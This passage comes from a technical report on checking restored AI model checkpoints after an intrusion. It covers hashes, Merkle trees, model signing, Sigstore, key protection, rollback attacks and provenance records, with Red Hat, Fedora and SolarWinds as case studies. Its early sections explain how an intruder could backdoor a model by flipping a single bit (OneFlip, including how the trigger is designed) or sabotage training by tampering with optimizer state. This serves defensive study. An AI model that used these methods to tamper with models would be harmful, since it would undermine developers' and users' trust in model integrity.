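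The demonstration used GPT-style language models of 1.5 billion and 6 billion weights, which are small by current standards. Edited models are often inconsistent. They may put the tower in Rome when asked directly but still give directions to it from a Paris railway station. But an intruder who wanted a model to recommend an unsafe software package might not need consistency. A general benchmark is a poor way to find such an edit, because it would have to include a question on the one fact that changed.

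### Model backdoors and single bits

A model backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, whereas an edited fact gives the wrong answer to anyone who asks about it. For example, a backdoored coding model might write sound programs unless the request contains a particular company's name. Attackers usually install a backdoor by training the model on examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. An intruder could do this by poisoning the developer's training data, or by copying a checkpoint, training it a little further elsewhere and putting it back.

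Changing the weights directly can take far less work, at least in image classifiers. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) presented OneFlip, an attack that installs a backdoor by changing a single bit.

The attack exploits the way computers store fractions. A standard 32-bit number has one bit for its sign, eight for an exponent that sets its rough size, and 23 for the remaining digits. Changing one bit can therefore have a tiny or enormous effect, as these changes to 0.75 show.

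| Bit changed | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.75 |
| Second bit of the remaining digits | 0.875 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 1.5 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | About 2.5 × 10³⁸ |

The last change would break the model immediately. OneFlip uses the moderate kind of change, like the one from 0.75 to 1.5. In the model's final layer, each weight connects one internal feature to one possible answer. The attacker searches this layer for a positive weight that a single bit flip would raise to between 1 and 2. Weights in these models are mostly between −1 and 1, so the altered weight becomes larger than its neighbours. The attacker then tests the flip on a small set of ordinary images and rejects any weight whose change lowers accuracy by more than 0.1%.

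Next, the attacker designs a trigger for the chosen weight, a faint pattern that greatly increases the matching feature when laid over an image. In the paper's example, the feature has a value of 0.1 on an ordinary image, so the flip raises its contribution to the score of the attacker's chosen answer from 0.075 to 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, which is too little to matter. With the trigger, the feature rises to 10 and contributes 15. The trigger also raises the scores of other answers, but the attacker's answer gets the highest score because the altered weight is the largest.

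Li and colleagues tested the attack on four image classifiers. They reported how little accuracy each model lost on ordinary images and how often the trigger produced the attacker's answer.

| Model | Images | Original accuracy | Accuracy lost | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 (everyday objects, 10 classes) | 87.45% | 0.01% | 99.96% |
| VGG-16 | GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 90.85% | 0.16% | 99.35% |
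| PreAct-ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 74.96% | 0.05% | 99.93% |
| ViT-B-16 | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 81.07% | 0.003% | 99.33% |

The last of these has about 86 million weights, so the attacker changed one bit out of roughly 2.8 billion. For comparison, Li and colleagues adapted an earlier backdoor method to the same models. It needed more than 2,000 changed bits and reduced accuracy more.

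The researchers made the change in a running machine's memory, using a technique called Rowhammer. An attacker on the same machine repeatedly reads certain rows of memory until the electrical disturbance changes a bit in a neighbouring row. This is hard to do reliably. *ROBBIN* (2026) objects that OneFlip and similar attacks don't account for the other bits that Rowhammer accidentally changes, and that their published success rates therefore don't carry over from one memory chip to another.

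The objection is serious for attacks on memory but matters much less for a stored checkpoint. An intruder who can write to the file can change exactly the bit they want, without accidental changes or the need for a vulnerable chip. The edited file is the same size as the original and loads the same way. Li and colleagues also note that a bit flipped in memory near the end of training would end up in the saved model, so a checkpoint could contain the change even if nobody edited the file.

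### How far the single-bit results apply to language models

All four OneFlip models sort images into a fixed list of classes, so the 99.6% average success rate can't be assumed to hold for chatbots. In a classifier, each final-layer weight directly affects the score of one class, and the attacker only needs the model to choose that class. In a language model, a final-layer weight affects the score of one word or piece of a word. Raising it might make the model repeat that word when a trigger appears, but an attacker would probably have to change many weights to make the model write subtly unsafe code, and further training is the more natural way to do that.

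The storage format offers less protection than the task does. Large language models often use a 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has the same eight exponent bits as the 32-bit one, so flipping one bit can still change a weight from 0.75 to 1.5. Many other models are quantized, meaning they store weights as small whole numbers to save memory. Changing a bit in a quantized weight has a more predictable effect, and *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a one-bit backdoor for quantized models called SoleFlip.

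Changing a single bit may be enough to break a large language model. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on such an attack. But a broken model is easier to notice than one with a hidden trigger, so it is the lesser worry for a developer inspecting restored files.

The size of a change to a model's weights is a poor guide to its effect. Abliteration changes a large share of the weights by small amounts, and the result is obvious to anyone who makes a harmful request. OneFlip changes only one weight, with an effect that is almost invisible without the trigger. A developer therefore can't treat a restored checkpoint as safe just because it differs from an older copy in only a few places. Even one differing bit is a reason to reject the file unless there is a legitimate explanation for it.

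### Tampered optimizer state

An intruder might also leave the weights unchanged and alter the numbers that affect later training. No public case is known, but the Adam optimizer's update rule shows what would be possible.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. The first, *m*, tracks the direction of recent adjustments, and the second, *v*, tracks their size by averaging their squares. Apart from a few small corrections, each step changes the weight by the learning rate times *m*/√*v*. With the usual settings, *m* keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next, so a false value planted by an intruder keeps moving the weight for a while after training resumes. The successive moves are 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on times the learning rate times the planted *m*/√*v*, and they add up to 9 times that product.

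Suppose the learning rate is 0.0001 and the intruder makes *m* a hundred times as large as √*v*. The weight then shifts by about 0.09 within a few dozen steps, which is larger than many weights in a large language model. An intruder who chose false values for each weight could in principle produce an edit like those described above. The weights file would match its recorded hash at the restore, and the harmful change would appear only in checkpoints saved afterwards. Gradient clipping, a common safeguard that limits the size of each new gradient, would not stop this because it doesn't affect the stored averages.

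An edit this large would be easy to find. In ordinary training *m* is rarely larger than √*v*, and with the usual settings it can never be a hundred times as large, so a short script could list every suspicious value. An intruder who stayed within the normal range could shift each weight by only about 0.0009 in this example, and later training might undo some of that. It would be easier to simply sabotage the run by setting *v* close to zero, which makes the next steps too large. This could spoil the run, and engineers might mistake the damage for ordinary instability.

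A developer that doubts its optimizer state can discard it, keep the weights and let Adam build new averages from zero. Engineers normally begin with a low learning rate and raise it gradually to soften the restart. They should also check the step counter and the position in the dataset, which many training checkpoints include. An incorrect step counter can result in the wrong learning rate, and an incorrect position can make the run repeat some data and skip the rest.

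## How do hashes and signatures show that a checkpoint is unchanged?

A developer who has a trustworthy earlier hash can compare it with the restored checkpoint's hash and detect a single flipped bit as reliably as a swapped model. Most of the practical difficulty comes from the size of the files and from harmless changes, such as converting to a new file format, that also change the hash.

### What a cryptographic hash guarantees

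A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. The most common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 letters and digits. It splits the file into 64-byte blocks and mixes each one, in order, into a running result. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash.

A hash helps protect a checkpoint because other files with the same hash are so hard to find. Many such files exist, since there are far more possible files than hashes. But an intruder would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts by trial and error to make an altered checkpoint match the original's SHA-256 hash, and no known shortcut makes this close to feasible.

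Matching a hash is easier if the intruder can shape both files, giving the developer a harmless one to hash and later swapping in a harmful one. With SHA-256 this still takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is infeasible. With the older function MD5, an ordinary computer can produce such a pair quickly. An MD5 hash from before the break-in is still fairly good evidence, because nobody has found a practical way to match the MD5 hash of an existing file, but one from the exposure window is much weaker. Simple checksums such as CRC32, which storage systems use to catch accidental damage, give no protection against tampering, since anyone can adjust a few bytes of an altered file to restore the old value.

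### From one file to a whole checkpoint

A large checkpoint may have hundreds of weight files, called shards, along with a tokenizer, a configuration and other small files. A manifest lists the path and hash of every file.

Verification has to show that the files belong together as well as that each one is unchanged. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that separate signatures let people mix and match signed files. For example, an intruder could put the chat template from an old release next to the current weights, and every file would still pass its check. A manifest that covers the whole set prevents this.

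Missing and extra files matter too. In Red Hat's demonstration, deleting one configuration file from a signed copy of an IBM model makes the check fail. An added file can be more dangerous, because a loading program might run it. The standard signing tool, described in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), ignores files related to Git (the usual system for tracking code versions) by default. Staff should delete these files from a restored model, because a successful check does not cover them.

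For finer detail, a developer can use a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. A program cuts the files into chunks and hashes each chunk. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. For four chunks A, B, C and D, with *H* for the hash function, the root is

*H*( *H*( *H*(A), *H*(B) ), *H*( *H*(C), *H*(D) ) )

If someone changes C, the root no longer matches the record. The hash for the pair A and B still matches, so the change must be in the other pair, and one more comparison finds it. Splitting a 1 TB checkpoint into 8,192-byte chunks produces about 122 million chunks, but finding a changed one takes only 27 steps down the tree.

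Locating a change this way works only if the developer kept the whole tree. If only the root survives, a mismatch shows that something changed but not where. A full tree for that checkpoint takes up about 8 GB, but using 64 MB chunks would shrink it to about 1 MB and still narrow the search usefully.

Knowing where a checkpoint changed lets staff replace one damaged chunk from another backup instead of discarding the whole copy. It also gives investigators a clue to the kind of change, since a change confined to one middle layer could be an edited fact, while changes across most layers look more like abliteration or further training.

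### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

An intruder who can write to the storage can edit a file, compute its new hash and put that hash in the manifest. Signing the manifest makes this change detectable, as long as the intruder cannot use the signing key. The program signs only the short manifest, so once it has hashed the files, signing a 1 TB model takes no longer than signing a small one.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a common format for this. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a small signature file that covers all of a model's files together. The signing program builds it in four steps:

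1. It hashes every file. For very large files it can hash portions separately, so that several processors can share the work.
2. It writes the paths and hashes into a manifest with a fixed layout, called an in-toto statement. In-toto is an existing standard for signed records of how people produced a piece of software.
3. It signs the statement and puts the statement and signature together in an "envelope", so that neither can go missing without the other.
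4. It adds whatever a checker will need, such as a certificate, and saves the result as a "Sigstore bundle" in a file of its own.

Keeping the signature in a separate file leaves the model's own files unchanged and works for any model format. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) rejects putting signatures inside the model files because programmers would have to adapt an ever-growing number of formats.

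To check a restored model, the program first confirms that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer. It then hashes the files on disk and compares each result with the signed list. The developer should run the program from a fresh copy on a clean machine, because a tampered copy could report success for any file. NVIDIA's instructions for its signed models also recommend checking the hash of the signing tool before installing it.

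### Keys, certificates and short-lived identities

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) explains that the format is the same whichever kind of key the developer uses. The choice of key matters a great deal after an intrusion, though.

In the simplest method, the developer keeps the private key in a file or on a hardware device. This works without any outside service, which is useful when most of the network is down. But anyone who copies the key can sign an altered checkpoint, and the signature will pass verification.

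A certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a particular person or organisation. The authority may be an outside company or a department of the developer, and it can revoke the certificate if the private key is stolen. The developer still has to protect the private key for months or years, and an internal authority may have been on the same network as the intruder.

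Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. It first verifies the identity of an engineer or automated training job through a login service such as Google's or GitHub's, then issues a certificate for a new key, valid just long enough to sign one model. It also records the signature in a transparency log, a shared record in which nobody can change past entries unnoticed. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that people can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

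| Method | What an intruder needs to forge a signature | Does the signature carry a reliable date? |
|---|---|---|
| Held key | The private key, or use of the device that holds it | No |
| Certificate | The private key, or control of the certificate authority | Not without a separate time-stamping service |
| Sigstore | Control of an accepted account or training job | Yes, if the log is trustworthy |

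The date may be the most valuable part of the signature in a recovery. An intruder who copied a held key in March could sign an altered checkpoint in May and label it as January's, and nothing in the signature would show that the label was false. With Sigstore, the forged signature would need a new log entry, dated May.

When Google announced version 1.0 of the signing library in April 2025, it recommended Sigstore as the default. Sigstore is probably the best choice for most developers, but it has weaknesses. An intruder who controls the training system can request a certificate in that system's name. The log would record the request, but this helps only if someone watches for unexpected entries, as Sigstore advises. An intruder can also get a valid signature with an ordinary email account, so staff have to tell the checking program which identity to accept. A developer that does not want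 to reveal its signing activity in a public log can run a private copy of the service, but then has to protect that copy too.

### Who signs models in 2026

The chip maker NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Customers check the signatures with a certificate downloaded from NVIDIA.

It is less certain that Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, has adopted the format. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists it with NGC as a site that had integrated the format, but later describes the work there as a prototype and an experiment. Kaggle automatically signed each model at upload, under the uploader's identity. Sigstore's announcement mentions Hugging Face and the training libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow only as places where developers could build signing in.

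The software is still young. Google called version 1.0 the first stable release, but the package page for version 1.1.1, from October 2025, lists its development status as "Alpha". There appears to be no public count of signed models for 2026.

These examples also concern published models. A company that signs only at release has no signatures for its unreleased checkpoints or optimizer state, which it would need to restore after a wipe. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends signing as early as possible, because a malicious insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication. A second signature at publication is still useful, since the developer can compare the two manifests to see whether anything changed in between.

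### What it costs to check everything

To hash a checkpoint, a computer has to read every byte of it. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 1 TB. Hashing it at 100 GB per second takes 10 seconds. At the same rate, an archive of 1,000 such checkpoints takes about 2 hours 47 minutes.

These figures cover only the weights. Adam's two running averages usually take 4 bytes each per weight, which adds 4 TB to every checkpoint. With this optimizer state included, the archive takes nearly 14 hours.

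Reaching 100 GB per second also requires many processors and drives. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL (1.6 billion weights, about 8.6 GB) took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. Saving the model took 34 seconds, so hashing could lengthen each save by about three-quarters.

Several processors cannot share the work of computing one file's SHA-256 hash, because each step depends on the result of the one before. A hash tree removes this limit by hashing chunks of the file separately. Gan and Ghodsi used one to move the work to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. A GPU can hash thousands of chunks at once. Their fastest design was between 11 and 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor, and the largest gains were for the hash function SHA-3. For SHA-256, the gains across their designs were only 1.1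 to 30 times on the same GPU, because modern processors have special instructions for it.

The comparison somewhat overstates the GPU's advantage, because the ordinary processor hashed each model as one long stream. A server that hashed many chunks at once on its own cores would narrow the gap. The largest model tested was also about 300 times smaller than the 500-billion-parameter example.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025), a paper by Intel researchers, proposes a similar system for larger models. The system loads a model into a GPU one chunk at a time, hashes each chunk and frees the memory, so the model can be larger than the GPU's memory. It builds a tree from the hashes. When a new version changes only some layers, the system reuses the earlier results for the others. Several GPUs can also hash different parts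 of a model and combine the results at the end.

Spoczynski and Melara estimate that checking a 100 GB model takes several minutes on an ordinary processor and seconds on a GPU. They estimate that checking 10,000 models of 50 GB each would take 50 to 100 hours on an ordinary processor. These figures are not timed benchmarks, and the two for ordinary processors don't quite agree, since the second implies a speed of 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, at which a 100 GB model would take about a minute. They also claim that a GPU takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That could only apply to data already in the GPU's memory, because the connection they describe carries 32 GB per second and would take about 31 milliseconds to deliver each gigabyte.

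The table uses these speeds for the 1 TB example. The speed of 2 GB per second is a round figure within the range that Spoczynski and Melara's estimate implies.

| Speed | One checkpoint (1 TB) | 1,000 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 GB/s (slowest hash in Gan and Ghodsi's example) | 50 minutes | 35 days |
| 2 GB/s (SHA-256 on one ordinary processor) | 8 minutes | 6 days |
| 32 GB/s (limit of one GPU's connection) | 31 seconds | 8 hours 41 minutes |
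| 100 GB/s (many machines or drives together) | 10 seconds | 2 hours 47 minutes |

Even the slower speeds are tolerable after an intrusion, because staff can check the checkpoint they need first and the rest of the archive later. A faster method helps only if the developer also used it to record the original hashes, because a hash tree's root differs from the SHA-256 hash of the whole file even when the tree uses SHA-256 throughout. A developer that recorded plain file hashes has to hash the files the same way again, but it can save time by hashing different shards on different processors.

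Both GPU systems are also designed to check the model close to where it runs. If a processor checks a file and then sends it to a GPU, an attacker may be able to change it on the way. Hashing the weights in GPU memory would detect that change, but it would not prevent a later one like the one Eclypsium made. The result is also reliable only if nobody has tampered with the hashing program. Spoczynski and Melara plan to use hardware to prove this, but they list it as a future capability that depends on new Intel technology.

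### When an innocent file fails the check

A hash mismatch shows that the bytes differ, but ordinary work on a model can cause that as well as tampering. Engineers may resave a 64-file checkpoint as 16 files to suit a different cluster. The weights are identical, but every file has a new hash. Converting a checkpoint from pickle to safetensors has the same effect.

Other changes alter the weights themselves. Converting a 32-bit number to bfloat16 keeps only about two or three significant digits, so 0.1 becomes 0.10009765625. Quantization rounds much more heavily. Nobody can recover the original numbers from the result, but staff can apply the same conversion to a trusted original and compare the two outputs. For quantization, this requires the same software and settings, and for some methods the same sample data. A developer that has only the original's hash cannot make this comparison. Spoczynski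 and Melara therefore treat every such conversion as a new model that needs its own hash and signature.

Disks, memory chips and processors also occasionally change a bit without reporting an error. If a restored file fails its check, staff should read and hash it again on another machine. A match on the second attempt suggests a fault in the first machine or its connection. If the second attempt produces the same wrong hash, the stored copy has probably changed, and staff should look for another copy that matches.

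### Hashing each tensor

A developer can avoid some false alarms by hashing the model's contents as well as its files. For each tensor (one of the tables of numbers that make up the weights), a program hashes the name, number type and shape, followed by the values in a fixed order. It then sorts the tensors by name and hashes the complete list. The final hash doesn't depend on how the developer divided the tensors among files.

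| Change | File hashes | Tensor hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights in a different number of files | Change | Stay the same |
| Pickle converted to safetensors | Change | Stay the same |
| 32-bit numbers converted to bfloat16 | Change | Change |
| Quantization | Change | Change |
| One corrupted or tampered weight | One file's hash changes | One tensor's hash changes |

The hash has to cover each tensor's name and shape as well as its numbers, because the same numbers under a different name or shape can make a different model. If a training system has split a tensor across several GPUs, the program has to reassemble it before hashing.

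Gan and Ghodsi's system hashes tensors in memory instead of files on disk, and can keep a separate hash for each tensor. It produced identical hashes on four types of NVIDIA GPU, so a developer could restore a model on different hardware and still compare it with the original. As of version 1.1.1, Sigstore's library could hash only files and parts of files, so a developer that wants tensor hashes has to record them itself.

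Tensor hashes can't replace file hashes because they don't cover the tokenizer, chat template or custom code, or any malicious instructions in a pickle file. Computing them also means loading the weights, which is risky with a suspect pickle file. Staff don't need tensor hashes unless the file hash doesn't match, in which case they should load the file only on an isolated machine.

### What a match proves

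If the recorded hash is trustworthy, a match proves that the file contains the same bytes as when someone computed the hash. It does not prove that this is the file the developer meant to restore. An intruder could replace the current model with a genuine older checkpoint from before the developer trained it to refuse harmful requests, and that checkpoint may have its own valid signature. The developer's record should therefore also include the model's name, version and training step, and staff should compare those as well as the hash.

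A matching hash does not show that the model was sound when someone computed the hash. Google's claim that signing lets every user trust a model depends on the assumption that nobody had compromised the training systems. Google (2023) had earlier acknowledged that a signature "cannot answer every question" users have about a model.

A valid signature does not show that a file was safe when it was signed. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders added malicious code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company then signed the result as usual. Customers who checked the signature would have found it valid, because the file had not changed since SolarWinds signed it. The Coalition for Secure AI cites the attack as a case of leaked signing keys, but the compromised build is the better-known failure.

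## Where must hashes and signing keys be kept so that an intruder cannot change them too?

A developer needs a hash registry, a record of each artifact's hash kept apart from the artifacts and out of an intruder's reach. Many teams instead keep a checkpoint's hashes in a text file next to the checkpoint. This is convenient and catches accidental damage, but an intruder who can overwrite the checkpoint can usually overwrite the text file too, and the altered checkpoint will then pass the check.

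Signatures need similar protection, because an intruder may be able to steal the signing key or get the developer's systems to sign an altered file.

### Valid signatures on hostile software

In August 2008 Red Hat, a Linux vendor, detected an intruder on its systems. According to Red Hat's *OpenSSH blacklist script* (2008), the intruder got a small number of tampered OpenSSH packages signed. Administrators use OpenSSH to log in to other machines, so it is a valuable target. Red Hat's *CVE-2008-3844*, the public entry for the tampering, confirms that the signatures came from a legitimate Red Hat key.

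Customers could not recognise the bad packages by checking signatures, so Red Hat published a list of them and a script that searched for them. The company was confident that its official update service had not distributed any, and as of 27 August nobody knew of copies elsewhere. This remedy depends on knowing everything the intruder signed, and a developer can't write a complete list if it keeps no log of what its signing system signs, or keeps the log where the intruder could edit it.

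CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes how the SolarWinds intruders altered the software before the company signed it. Their program checked every second whether SolarWinds was building its Orion network-management product. During a build, it replaced one source file with a malicious version, then restored the original. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims With SUNBURST Backdoor* (2020) dates the signature on one of the resulting files to 24 March 2020 and reports several signed malicious updates between March and May.

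Revoking a signing certificate also affects sound software signed with it. SolarWinds planned to revoke its certificate on 8 March 2021, but had also used it to sign products not known to be affected, according to a company notice reproduced by the reseller Prologic. An AI developer that signs everything with one key would have the same problem with years of checkpoints. Using a new key for each project or quarter limits how many sound artifacts lose their signature when one key becomes suspect.

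### Protecting the hash registry

RAND recommends isolating the storage that holds weights, but none of its controls for model weights covers where to keep the hashes or who should control them. Developers can use several arrangements, which work best together.

The simplest safeguard is to have different administrators for the hash registry and the training cluster. An intruder with one stolen administrator account can then alter a checkpoint or its recorded hash, but not both. Like the backup servers, the registry should not use the company's ordinary login system. The training system needs permission to add hashes for new checkpoints, so an intruder there can still register an altered checkpoint as a new one.

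Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a record until a date set in advance. Some services also offer a weaker mode in which certain administrators can lift the lock, which gives little protection if the intruder has stolen one of their accounts. Even the strict mode will preserve a false entry, and it usually allows someone to add a newer entry for the same checkpoint. If an intruder adds one that matches an altered file, a program that looks up the latest entry will approve that file, so staff should look up the oldest. The lock, like backups, also has to outlast a long intrusion.

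An offline copy probably gives the most protection for the effort. One root hash for each of 1,000 checkpoints fills only about 20 printed pages, which the developer can put in a safe or leave with its lawyers. It could also publish the hashes, since the hash of a large private checkpoint reveals nothing useful about the weights. The list would, however, show how many checkpoints the developer had made. An offline copy also goes out of date. If staff update it every Friday, a checkpoint saved on Monday has no offline record for four days.

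### Protecting the signing key

A hardware security module is a device that signs files on request but does not let anyone copy out the private key. *New Red Hat Signing Keys* (Cox, 2007) explains that Red Hat adopted one because its older key was a file on disk, protected by a passphrase, and an intruder who captured both could have signed anything.

In August 2008, the same month as the Red Hat intrusion, an intruder broke into Fedora, a Linux project that Red Hat sponsors. The intruder used an administrator's stolen login key to reach a machine where staff signed packages, then installed an altered copy of the signing software. The altered copy could have captured the signing key's passphrase the next time anyone signed a package. Staff noticed the change about 20 minutes later, before anyone had used the software, according to *Update and Report on Fedora August 2008 Intrusion* (Frields,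 2009). Fedora still replaced its signing key.

If the key had been held in hardware, the passphrase would have been useless for copying it, but an intruder may still be able to use the device to sign packages. The packages that the intruder got signed at Red Hat included some for version 5 of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which Cox had announced would use a hardware-held key. Red Hat's notices do not identify the key that signed these packages, but if the company kept to its plan, the intruder got hostile packages signed without ever having a copy of the key.

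Keeping the signing key in hardware is still worthwhile, because an intruder who could only use the device can no longer sign once responders cut off access, whereas one who copied the key can produce false signatures for years afterwards.

A destructive intruder may also wipe or disable the signing device. Red Hat's *Product Signing Keys* lists a separate disaster-recovery key for this situation. The key's public half comes with the operating system, so customers' machines can already check signatures made with the private half. A developer that keeps such a key has to protect it as carefully as the main one.

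Staff can check old signatures without any private key, but they need the right public key. If an intruder replaces the public key on the machine that checks signatures, files signed with the intruder's key will pass. The developer should therefore print the public key's fingerprint (its hash) and keep it with the offline hashes.

An organisation can also require several people to sign. The Update Framework, a design for distributing software updates safely, lets an organisation set the minimum number of keys needed to sign an update, so an attacker who steals fewer cannot get a false update accepted. If a developer requires signatures from three of five keys, an intruder has to steal or misuse three, and the developer can lose two and still sign.

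Training runs save checkpoints too often for three people to approve each one, but they could approve a weekly list of hashes. Requiring their approval makes it much harder to sign a file secretly. It does little about a file that was bad before it reached the approvers, because a person can't tell from a hash whether the file is sound. For example, several honest engineers would probably have approved the SolarWinds updates.

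### Rollback protection

Swapping the current model for a genuine older checkpoint, as described earlier, is a rollback attack. The Update Framework defends against such attacks on software updates by numbering its signed records. Each machine stores the highest number so far and rejects any record with a lower one. The records also expire, so an attacker can't keep offering an old one indefinitely. A developer could number its checkpoint records in the same way.

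Rollbacks are harder to detect during recovery because a newly rebuilt machine doesn't store the highest record number. Restoring January's checkpoint in May is also a rollback, though a legitimate one. If the last genuine record was number 41, staff should take that number from the offline registry, enter it on the rebuilt machines, and sign record 42, naming January's checkpoint as the current version.

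An intruder who can sign records may also try a fast-forward attack, raising the version number far beyond its real value. A machine that has accepted a record numbered 1,000,000 will reject a genuine record numbered 42 as outdated. Staff then have to reset the count on every affected machine.

### How a transparency log works

A transparency log lets people outside the developer's organization detect a rewritten record, even if the intruder controls the server that stores the log. The log arranges its entries in a hash tree like the one described earlier for checkpoints. In a log of signatures, each entry might contain a checkpoint's hash, the signer's identity and the date.

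Take a log with four entries, whose hashes are *h*₁ to *h*₄. The log joins them in pairs:

*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂)

*h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄)

*R*₄ = *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

*R*₄ is the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the server supplies *h*₄ and *h*₁₂, which form an inclusion proof. The verifier hashes entry 3 to get *h*₃, computes *h*₃₄ and then the root, and compares the result with *R*₄. For a log with a million entries, an inclusion proof needs only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

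Sigstore recommends storing the inclusion proof with the model. Staff can then check a restored model while the log server is down, provided they have a trustworthy copy of the root or of the log's public key. With the key, they can check the log's signature on a root.

Suppose two more entries arrive. The new root is

*R*₆ = *H*(*R*₄, *h*₅₆)

where *h*₅₆ joins the hashes of the new entries. Anyone who kept the old root can ask the server for *h*₅₆, compute *H*(*R*₄, *h*₅₆) and compare it with the new root. A match proves that the first four entries are still the same. If an intruder had replaced entry 2, those entries would no longer produce *R*₄, and the intruder could not in practice find a false *h*₅₆ to hide the difference. This is a consistency proof. It takes a few more hashes when the old log does not fill a complete tree, but works the same way.

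Both proofs depend on somebody having a genuine root. An intruder who controls the server could build a false log from scratch and supply correct proofs for it, and anyone who had never seen the real log could not tell it was false. The intruder could also keep two logs, showing the real one to the auditors and the false one to the recovery team.

Outside witnesses solve this problem. A witness is an independent organisation that regularly asks for the log's latest root and signs it if it is consistent with the last one it saw. The recovery team accepts only roots that enough witnesses have signed. Each root is 32 bytes and reveals nothing about the entries, so a developer can use witnesses and still keep its log private.

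Witnesses are especially useful after a wipe. If the intruder destroys the log server, staff may still find a copy of the entries on an old laptop or in a backup they don't fully trust. They can rebuild the tree from that copy and compare its root with one that the witnesses signed. If the roots match, the entries are complete and unchanged, wherever the copy came from.

Someone can add a false entry to a transparency log. The log can only ensure that the entry stays visible and that nobody can later claim it predates a particular witnessed root.

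### Sorting artifacts by date

Once a developer has a record that the intruder could not change, it can sort its artifacts by when it made each one and when it recorded the hash. Suppose three checkpoints survive in the earlier example, where the exposure window ran from 10 January to 15 May.

| Checkpoint | Saved | Hash recorded out of the intruder's reach | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|---|
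| A | 20 December | 20 December | Nobody has changed it since before the intrusion |
| B | 22 December | 3 February | Nobody has changed it since 3 February |
| C | 30 January | 30 January | Nobody has changed it since 30 January |

Comparing hashes is enough to show whether A was altered, but the intruder could have altered B between 10 January and 3 February, before anyone recorded its hash. For B, the developer needs evidence from before 10 January. The 4 January backup should contain a copy of B, and if that backup was offline from then on, staff can compare the two copies. A hash emailed to a business partner before 10 January would also work, if the partner still has the email.

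A hash can't show that checkpoint C is sound, because C may already have been unsound when the developer saved it. To show that, the developer would have to repeat the training or find other evidence.

The recording date has to be the date when the intruder could no longer change the hash. If staff had written A's hash on 20 December in a file that the intruder could edit until 15 May, a match would show only that A matched the recorded hash in May.

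Fedora's scheduled backup of 12 August 2008 is a real example of an artifact like C. It started at 21:33, about 13 hours after the intruder had installed an altered OpenSSH package on the machine. A hash recorded that night would have continued to match the backup, even though the backup contained the altered package. Frields reports that staff restored the backup to a secure location during the investigation. To check that the build system itself was clean, they compared its contents with known source code, which took about 63 hours.

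Investigators may also revise the starting date of the window. The Hacker News (2021) reported that early evidence placed the SolarWinds intruders in the company's build and signing systems by October 2019, but investigators later dated the first breach to 4 September. A copy made on 20 September 2019 would have looked safe until they revised the date, and doubtful after that. The October evidence was also easy to overlook because, according to Krebs on Security (2021), the update SolarWinds sent out that month contained only the intruders' test code. The intruders added the actual backdoor by February 2020.

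A developer should therefore prefer a copy from well before the estimated break-in, and sort everything again if the estimate changes. In the example, moving the start of the window from 10 January back to 15 December would leave even A in doubt.

### What provenance records add

A checkpoint saved after 15 May could still be unsafe if the developer trained it from C. Staff can't tell this from the date it was saved, so they need provenance records that list what went into each checkpoint.

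Most AI teams already use experiment-tracking software that records training runs and their results. These records are useful leads, but *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) points out that the software usually doesn't authenticate them. An intruder who can edit the tracking database could remove C from the history of a later checkpoint.

Two projects from ordinary software offer a basis for stronger records. SLSA (Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts) gives staged guidance on protecting software builds and defines a format for recording how a build produced an artifact. The in-toto project, whose statement layout the model-signing format borrows, also lets a developer check that the expected people or systems carried out the steps in the expected order.

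Atlas, a framework from Intel, extends this approach to the whole life of a model. A program on each training system hashes the inputs and outputs of each step. It then signs a record of the step that includes the hashes of the inputs' own records. This links each model to all its ancestors, so altering an early record breaks every later link. The signed records go into an append-only log. Training runs inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can also prove which software it is running.

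Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype while fine-tuning the small language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. It added less than 8% overhead to training. They call these tests preliminary. A large training run would be harder to cover because it runs mostly on GPUs, where support for this kind of proof was still limited.

Atlas is also harder to rely on for recovery, because it assumes that the log service is trustworthy and that the organisations involved manage their keys and networks well. After a serious intrusion, a developer may not be able to assume either, so the developer would still need witnesses or offline copies of the log's roots.

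The tracing itself is simple if the records are reliable. Suppose the developer resumed work on rebuilt systems in late May and now has these checkpoints, leaving out B:

| Checkpoint | Saved | Made from | In doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 December | A new training run | No |
| C | 30 January | A | Yes |
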